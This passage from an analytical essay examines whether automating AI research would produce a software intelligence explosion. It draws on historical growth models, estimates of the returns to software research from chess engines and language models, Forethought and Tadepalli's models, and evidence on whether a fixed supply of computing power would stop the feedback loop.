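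By then the law had already failed. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula gives 1.7%, and then fell by half. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to 2.5% in 1987 and over 15% in 2020. Nielsen's *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the slowdown to about 1963. The total stayed above the formula's prediction for so long only because growth in the 1950s and 1960s had been faster than predicted. Anyone who checked the growth rate instead of the total could have seen the failure some twenty years earlier. Similarly, an AI capability index can remain above a forecast for some time after the acceleration assumed in the forecast has ended.

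The good fit had also never established a precise date. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 fits the estimates reasonably well too.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, and the equation had no variable for how many children people want. The blog post suggests that the equation lacked finite resources, which are an obvious reason for growth to slow, but starvation and lack of space didn't cause this slowdown. A law that depends on one causal relationship can fail within a decade when that relationship changes, even if it fit the previous two thousand years of data.

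### Ideas, food and people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied the mechanism that von Foerster's group had only sketched. It has two parts. The first is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once, so technology A grows at a rate proportional to population N:

growth rate of A = gN

The second comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology produces more food, and population rises until people are back at subsistence. Since land is fixed, output is A·N^α with α below 1, and output per person stays constant only if N rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and

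growth rate of N = gN/(1−α)

This is the growth equation with p = 2. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people, who together have ideas 3% faster.

Kremer checked the model against world population growth, which was roughly proportional to population for most of history, or until 1950 in DeLong's (1998) summary. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. The model predicts that the regions that began with more people should have advanced faster, and they did. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This comparison tests the model on cases that the curve was not fitted to, but there are only a handful of them, and they differed in much besides population,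 such as their crops and animals.

Kremer's loop closely resembles the one proposed for AI. In both, better technology supports more researchers, who improve the technology. Under L = CA, AI labour rises with efficiency just as population once rose with the food supply. Unlike the chain reaction, then, this analogy shares the causes of the growth as well as its shape. But Kremer's first equation favours faster growth because it amounts to assuming λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find.

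The comparison also gives a reason why growth stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output had accelerated over the previous 10,000. Davidson attributes the change to the demographic transition, in which richer people have fewer children. More output no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop. AI could restore it, since a company with more money can buy more chips to run more AI workers. Whether growth would then accelerate depends on λ and β.

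### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

Kremer's model implies that growth speeds up smoothly as population rises. In a 2000 paper, Hanson instead read the same history as a series of separate exponentials, fitting two million years of world output with three modes of growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 909 years among farmers, and under industry its doubling time is approaching 6.3 years. Each mode was between 100 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If another transition of that size followed, the world economy would double about every two weeks.

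That forecast rests on only two ratios. Hanson's curve also doesn't identify a cause common to both transitions, so we can't check whether AI would supply it. And the curve describes the whole world economy. A new growth mode would be extremely fast by our standards, but it wouldn't require any single project to pull ahead of the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether one project would.

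Roodman returned to the smooth curve and added random shocks for events like plagues and wars. The technical paper behind his essay, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Apart from these shocks, the growth rate in the model is proportional to output raised to a power B, so p is 1 + B in the notation used for AI. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

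Most of the actual record falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulated histories, which is a close fit. In the median simulation from 2019 onward, output reaches infinity in 2047. If the equation is right, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a hint that the world economy is unstable and might either surge or collapse. In a version of the model that includes natural resources that the economy uses up, output shoots up and then crashes.

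Roodman also ran a more demanding test, fitting the model only to data before a given year and then comparing its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast. Output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier surge. The four readings since 1990 were all unusually low. If the model were right, these errors should be random. Instead, growth in the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Both facts fit separate jumps in growth better than a smooth acceleration.

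Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reexamined the data and found very little support for a smooth acceleration before the industrial revolution. Most of the early figures are guesses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Several archaeological datasets, including some that use radiocarbon dates to track population, did not clearly show a smooth acceleration either. When Garfinkel fitted Roodman's kind of equation to population data up to 1700, B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. A value of zero would mean exponential growth, so the data don't rule that out even if taken at face value.

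A plausible error in one estimate would turn the early acceleration in DeLong's population series into a slowdown. The series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,140 in the second. But if the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slowed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that an error of this size, a factor of 1.5, was easily possible.

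Agreement between studies adds less support than it seems to, because the studies rely on much the same guesses about the past. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, using DeLong's data. Hanson also relied mainly on DeLong, who took the population figures from Kremer. Since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence before 1800, early estimates of output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a constant.

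Christiano still preferred the smooth curve. He argued that three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong, and that the best data, from after 1500, show growth speeding up over centuries rather than at a single moment. Garfinkel answered that a transition between two modes could easily take a few centuries, and that crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, gave population a boost that was partly luck. He also thought that farming and industrial societies differ too much in energy sources, education and institutions for one equation to cover both. He concluded that the two accounts were about equally plausible.

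In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer's model requires, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman is right mathematically, but his broader hypothesis is harder to refute with poor data, because growth with a B of 0.1 looks almost exactly like steady growth. *A note on historical economic growth*, which considers the dispute from the viewpoint of people who expect AI to speed up growth, concludes that the historical record fits acceleration reasonably well but is ambiguous.

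Economic history shows that growth rates can rise enormously. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its early doublings took a thousand years or more. A century or two of steady growth therefore doesn't rule out another large increase, but we can't derive a value of p for AI research from this history.

### When ideas get harder to find

The strongest historical evidence against an explosion is the decline in research productivity, which is the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of researchers working on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that it had fallen nearly everywhere they looked.

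| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (density) | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The number of components on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. These figures show that β is well above zero, which counts strongly against the expectation that a self-improving AI would find each step as easy as the one before.

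They don't show that β is larger than λ, which it must be to prevent acceleration. Chips are the best example. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so the return to research, r, was about 5. Ideas were getting harder to find, but very slowly compared with how much each one achieved.

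We can put this into Solomonoff's model of machine researchers who think faster as chips improve, where β was 0 and the doubling times added up to four years. An r of 5 means that β is 0.2 if λ is 1. Then p is 1.8 instead of 2, and the total rises only from 4 years to 4.7. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity hardly affects the result once the researchers speed up along with the chips. (In reality they would have to wait for new factories, so the doubling times could not shrink like this for long.)

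The US economy as a whole is very different. Bloom and colleagues estimate its β at about 3, so doubling research effort brings only a third of a doubling in productivity. If the only effect of better technology were to multiply the researchers, p would be about −1, and each doubling would take four times as long as the last.

But technology also raises output, which pays for more workers and machines of every kind. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. In a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy can then invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36.

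This example leaves out the growing difficulty of research, but the result can still hold when that is included. Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that models like Jones's are consistent with steady growth since 1880, but also allow growth to accelerate if extra output leads to extra people. In an economy with AI workers, extra output could lead to extra chips instead.

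Bloom and colleagues could not have observed such a loop, because none of the researchers in their data were produced by the research. They measured how fast ideas get harder to find, and the rates they found differ more than tenfold between chips and the whole economy, so neither can be used as an estimate for AI software. They also calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so their figure includes spending on laboratories and equipment, which better software would not multiply.

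## Does AI software improve fast enough to sustain the feedback loop?

The return to research, r, must exceed 1 for better algorithms alone to keep speeding up progress. It was about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the US economy, so we can't use another field's value for AI software. Researchers have instead estimated r from software itself. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of the ranges around them include 1.

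### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, steady growth means that each doubling of effort brings r doublings of efficiency, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

Cunningham and colleagues work through a simple case. On one estimate, the algorithmic efficiency of language models triples each year. The staff of the leading laboratories and the stock of chips available for experiments have also each roughly tripled every year. Growth rates here are continuous, so tripling every year is a growth rate of ln 3, and r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, which is on the threshold. If staff and chips had doubled each year instead, r would be 1.6, and if they had quadrupled, r would be 0.8.

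Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both sides of the threshold with a toy model. The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, r is 0.63. Because the workforce only doubles each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is 1.7 and the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months.

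The division is exact only if growth has been steady. It overestimates r when progress is slowing down and underestimates it when progress is speeding up. Suppose λ is 0.5, effort grows at 20% a year, and efficiency grows at 50% a year, but efficiency's growth rate is shrinking by a tenth each year. The division gives 50/20 = 2.5, but the true r is 1.25, because β has to be large enough to account for the slowdown as well.

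The method also assumes that the measured effort caused the progress. Any two growing quantities have a ratio, even if neither affects the other. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the data behind the estimate of a third for the US economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that 66 years of data were about as useful for separating λ from β as three unrelated years would be. At the usual level of confidence, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. These data therefore don't establish that research raises productivity, though there may be other reasons to believe it.

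### Chess and four other kinds of software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for more than a decade. The developers measure how many rating points each new version gains, and how many the program gains from more computing power. Doubling the computing power adds about 99 points, so a version that gains 99 points on the same hardware counts as one doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the volume of experiments the project completed each day, counted in test games, or "tests".

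From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew at 55% a year and the number of tests at 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements of efficiency and allowed for random jumps. They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. This estimate of r is below the threshold of 1. If AI researchers improved themselves with the same λ and β, p would be 0.92 and each doubling would take 6% longer than the last.

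Unlike the figures for the US economy, the chess data show some effect of effort on progress. But volunteers may also run more tests when the program seems about to improve, and the data can't show how much of the relationship is due to this.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject.

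| Software | Time for efficiency to double | r by simple division | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Learning to play Atari games, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

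All four medians are above 1, but each rests on a single data point. Erdil and colleagues started from a very broad guess, in which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on the one growth rate they had. This narrows the guess considerably, but one data point isn't enough to test whether the equation fits. Some of the data points are also rough. For instance, the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with another paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

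Epoch AI's own summary of this work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives the most weight to chess because its data are best. It treats the chess result as weak evidence against an explosion and the whole set as inconclusive. Two of the more favourable results also don't measure how efficiently AI systems run, which the loop depends on. The vision figure concerns the computing power needed to train a system, and the Atari figure concerns the number of examples a system needs to learn from.

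### Forethought's adjustments

In a March 2025 report, Forethought used the vision estimate of 1.4 as its main starting point and looked outside AI for a check on it. Across many families of algorithms, the median family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States had grown by about 7% a year. Together, these rates suggest an r of 4, a figure Forethought advised readers to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

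The report then raised its estimate of r for two reasons. Developers also improve AI systems after the main training run, by giving them tools or training them further on particular tasks, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might raise it by another factor of two. The resulting best guess was 1 to 4, which Forethought cut to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario where the stock of chips stops growing.

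Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published that August, set out a similar calculation in steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
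| Researchers stop getting larger machines, with easy discoveries at each new scale (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software approaches its limits, up to 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The doubling in the second row is based on Forethought's estimate of how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as one gain in its capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so the report used 2. Without this doubling, the calculation ends at 0.6. Forethought chose the fourth row's adjustment by judgement, without a formula, and the last depends on a guess that software can become ten billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

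Forethought allowed for this uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range lies above 1 on this scale, which is why Forethought put the chance that progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research at 60%. The percentage depends on the width of the range as well as its middle. If Forethought had chosen a factor of 1.5 either side, the chance would have been 72% on the same evidence.

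### A model with two returns

All of these estimates assume that research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, a million copies of an AI system may be no use for a task that none of them can do.

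Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into a large number of tasks, all of them necessary to some extent. AI progress can increase *capability*, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, or *efficiency*, the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones. Tadepalli also assumes that the number of human researchers and the chips that run AI researchers stay fixed.

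Two limits then apply to research effort:

- It can't exceed the combined labour of the humans and the AI systems. Only efficiency raises this limit significantly. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips just have more tasks to cover.
- It can't exceed what is possible when AI labour is unlimited but humans still have to do the remaining tasks. Only capability raises this limit.

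The second limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another:

greatest possible effort = human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the research tasks, infinitely many AI researchers would raise total research effort only 5.9-fold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. So a software intelligence explosion is possible in this model without AI ever doing all of the research, as long as the share of tasks that AI can't do keeps shrinking fast enough.

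Each limit has its own return, which is the number of times the limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth rate of effort]

Both returns have to exceed 1. In the long run, the limit that rises more slowly determines the pace, so a very high return on one side can't make up for a low return on the other. The efficiency return is r, applied to the computing power needed to run AI systems.

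#### Measuring efficiency

Tadepalli estimates how fast efficiency grows by taking a weighted average of four sources. Half of the weight goes to the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the fall in this price implies that efficiency rises 3.2-fold each year. The other half is split equally among three estimates of training efficiency. In the first two, the computing power needed for training halves every 8.4 months for language models and every 9 months for image recognition. The third counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, which brought a gain of just 2.6-fold in eleven years.

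The average growth rate is 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a rate of 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07. If either growth rate were wrong by 7%, the result could fall below 1.

#### Measuring capability

Nobody has published a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates the share AI can do from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. A system with a longer horizon can then do more tasks, and how many more depends on how the work is spread across short and long tasks.

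Tadepalli measures that spread using 96 tasks from METR's tests that skilled people have completed under timed conditions. Task lengths above four hours roughly follow a power law, under which each doubling of the horizon removes 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, but counts only the growth from algorithms because the rest would end if the stock of chips stopped growing. Together these figures give a capability return of 3.45.

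That estimate is well above 1, but it depends on a power law fitted to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli fits it to all tasks above one hour, each doubling removes only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike the work of choosing what to investigate. If AI systems have much shorter horizons on that kind of work, the human-only share is larger than the model implies and may be shrinking more slowly.

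#### The simulated draws

Tadepalli gave each input a range that covered the published evidence, drew 200,000 random combinations from those ranges, and calculated both returns each time.

| | Central estimate | Median draw | 95% of draws | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

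(The median capability return is well below the central estimate because two of its inputs, σ and the spread of task lengths, could plausibly be much lower than their central values but not much higher.)

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, which count as explosions. Only efficiency fell short in 37% of draws, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so the model gives stronger evidence about which return is likely to hold back an explosion than about whether one will happen.

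### What 49% means

The 49% figure is the share of combinations that pass the test, out of those drawn from ranges that one researcher chose to cover a small and inconsistent literature. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The result does show that someone who accepts the model can't tell from the published figures which side of the threshold we are on. Tadepalli's calculation is more informative than a 50% guess made in ignorance because it identifies the unknown that matters most, the growth rate of efficiency. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

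The percentage also depends on how much we trust each source. The estimate of 2.6-fold in eleven years implies a growth rate about a tenth as high as the other three. If we drop it and give its weight to the other two training estimates, the efficiency return rises to 1.24 and exceeds 1 in about two-thirds of draws instead of 56%. If we relied on it alone, the return would be 0.1. We can't use random draws to decide whether improvements that work only in large models should count toward the loop.

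The percentage also doesn't measure how dramatic an explosion would be. A draw counts toward it even if the lower return is only 1.01. At the central value of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate of AI technology by only 5%. In the model, this growth still reaches infinity at a finite date, but nobody would notice the acceleration for a long time.

Tadepalli's model leaves out several things that could change the answer in either direction. It doesn't include the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which might run short. It also assumes that humans always keep some tasks, so it can't describe what happens once AI does everything. Some forecasts of an explosion depend on AI having much better judgement than any human about which experiments to run, but the model would count such an AI only as a more efficient worker on that one task.

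### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from the part of AI progress that larger training runs don't explain, because no one observes it directly. Any error in the estimated effect of computing power therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate. Researchers also disagree about what to include. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of 3-fold a year for the main training run, and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. Another study finds much slower gains in small models, about 1.5-fold a year.

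Gains look far larger when measured by price, but prices also reflect factors other than better software. The price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Part of that drop comes from better chips and from changes in what companies charge. Companies also spend more on training small models so that they are cheap to run, which moves the cost from running the models to training them.

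Research effort is just as hard to measure. A count of a company's employees may include new staff who sell its products, and the latest researchers to join may be less productive than the first. Erdil and colleagues add that narrow measures of a young field tend to grow much faster than broad ones because the narrow ones start from almost nothing. A laboratory also benefits from research by universities and rivals that it did not pay for. Some apparent improvements in algorithms may really be improvements in training data, and a headcount does not include the money spent on that data.

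Research effort also includes computing power. If two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which grows 3.7-fold a year, and a third on staff, whose numbers grow 2.3-fold, total effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. The table shows r for three measures of effort and three rates of efficiency growth.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research and engineering staff across the sector (up 1.23-fold a year) | Staff at leading laboratories (up 2.4-fold) | Staff and experimental computing power (up 3.2-fold) |
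|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Each of these growth rates has appeared in the literature, and the resulting values of r range from 0.4 to 11. The extremes are implausible, partly because staff numbers across the whole sector are probably a poor guide to the few companies that build the most advanced models. But even if we use only the last two columns and gains of 3-fold to 10-fold, r could be anything from 1 to 2.6.

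The dates of the data don't match either. Tadepalli compares staff growth since late 2022 with price data from April 2024 to November 2025 and with training data that start in 2012. Cunningham and colleagues take their efficiency figure from a 2024 study but use more recent figures for staff and chips. These mismatches matter more as AI systems do more of the work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If those systems contribute significantly to research, effort is now growing much faster than headcount, and measuring effort by headcount would make r look too high.

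The estimate of r for language models is the most relevant and one of the least secure. In Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put r at 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and at 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The language model range lies entirely above the threshold. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. The ranges cover only the errors that the method allows for, not the possibility that the researchers counted the wrong inputs.

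AI companies could narrow the range by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the computing power used for models trained since 2024, the number of researchers (excluding other staff), and total research spending. With those figures, outsiders could calculate r from the right two growth rates, measured over the same years. But the stock of chips grew throughout those years, which may have helped researchers find better algorithms. Even an exact r for the past could therefore be too high for a laboratory whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

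## Would a fixed supply of computing power stop the loop?

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a leading company could run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands it employs now. If those millions have to share roughly the same computing power for experiments, most may add very little. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

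### When extra researchers stop helping

The objection turns on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power for experiments. (Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 concerned substitution between research tasks instead.) Economists usually combine two inputs like this:

research effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight of computing power. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

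| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | unlimited | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many researchers there are, though the ceiling can be high. Forethought's note finds that, with σ at 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A year's progress would then take twelve days, which would be a dramatic change even without further acceleration. But the ceiling is sensitive to γ. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight instead of half, the ceiling at the same σ drops from 32 to less than 8.

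Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this does to the condition for explosive growth once AI can do everything a human researcher does:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it becomes (1 − γ)r > 1.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as research goes on. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

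Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share of research spending at about two-thirds. Even in the middle case, that would make γ two-thirds and raise the threshold for r from 1 to 3, which is higher than all of their central estimates of r.

### One set of accounts, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more of an input when it gets cheaper, and σ determines how much more:

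ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power)

Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to wages. If σ is 2, the company uses four times as much of it per employee, so its spending on computing power doubles relative to its spending on staff. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much per employee, and its relative spending on computing power falls by 30%.

The price of computing power fell steeply compared with wages, and the companies shifted more of their spending to computing power. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this reading, researchers can readily make up for a shortage of chips, so the objection fails.

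But this treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in every year. Researchers who want to improve the largest models may need experiments of nearly the same size, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which K is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses to train its leading models. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

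The same accounts can give opposite answers, depending on whether the input is defined as computing power or as frontier experiments. Suppose that wages stay constant while a unit of computing power becomes ten times cheaper and the largest training runs become a hundred times larger. A frontier-sized experiment then costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their money on computing. If the input is computing power, they spent a larger share on something that had become cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. If the input is frontier experiments, they spent a larger share on something that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

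The second answer survived every check that Whitfill and Wu made, and the first survived most of them.

| Data | σ with computing power | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all of these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, though only by about one standard error. They don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ by a very large amount.

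The data are weak evidence in either case. There are fewer than thirty yearly observations, and none records how much computing power a company used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. (The 90% estimate for the same company and year implies nine times the amount used for final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently.) A constant error in this ratio would not matter, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments in the data never changes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

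### Algorithms that need large training runs

Chips may also limit how much a new algorithm helps after its discovery. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which algorithms were responsible.

The researchers started with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the network needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The researchers then multiplied all the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an LSTM, an older kind of network. This predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement from combining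 the changes was 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from. In a small training run of 10^16 operations, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a gain of only about 20-fold.

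Measured efficiency can rise for years without a new idea, because an old idea can improve efficiency more as training runs get larger. One of the study's examples is a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use a technique called mixture of experts. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no progress. The 63% annual growth would also stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. The growing stock of chips may therefore explain much of the speed of past growth in algorithmic efficiency, from which researchers calculate r. This study is also the source of the low figure in Tadepalli's average, 2.6-fold in eleven years.

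Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising A further has no effect without more chips.

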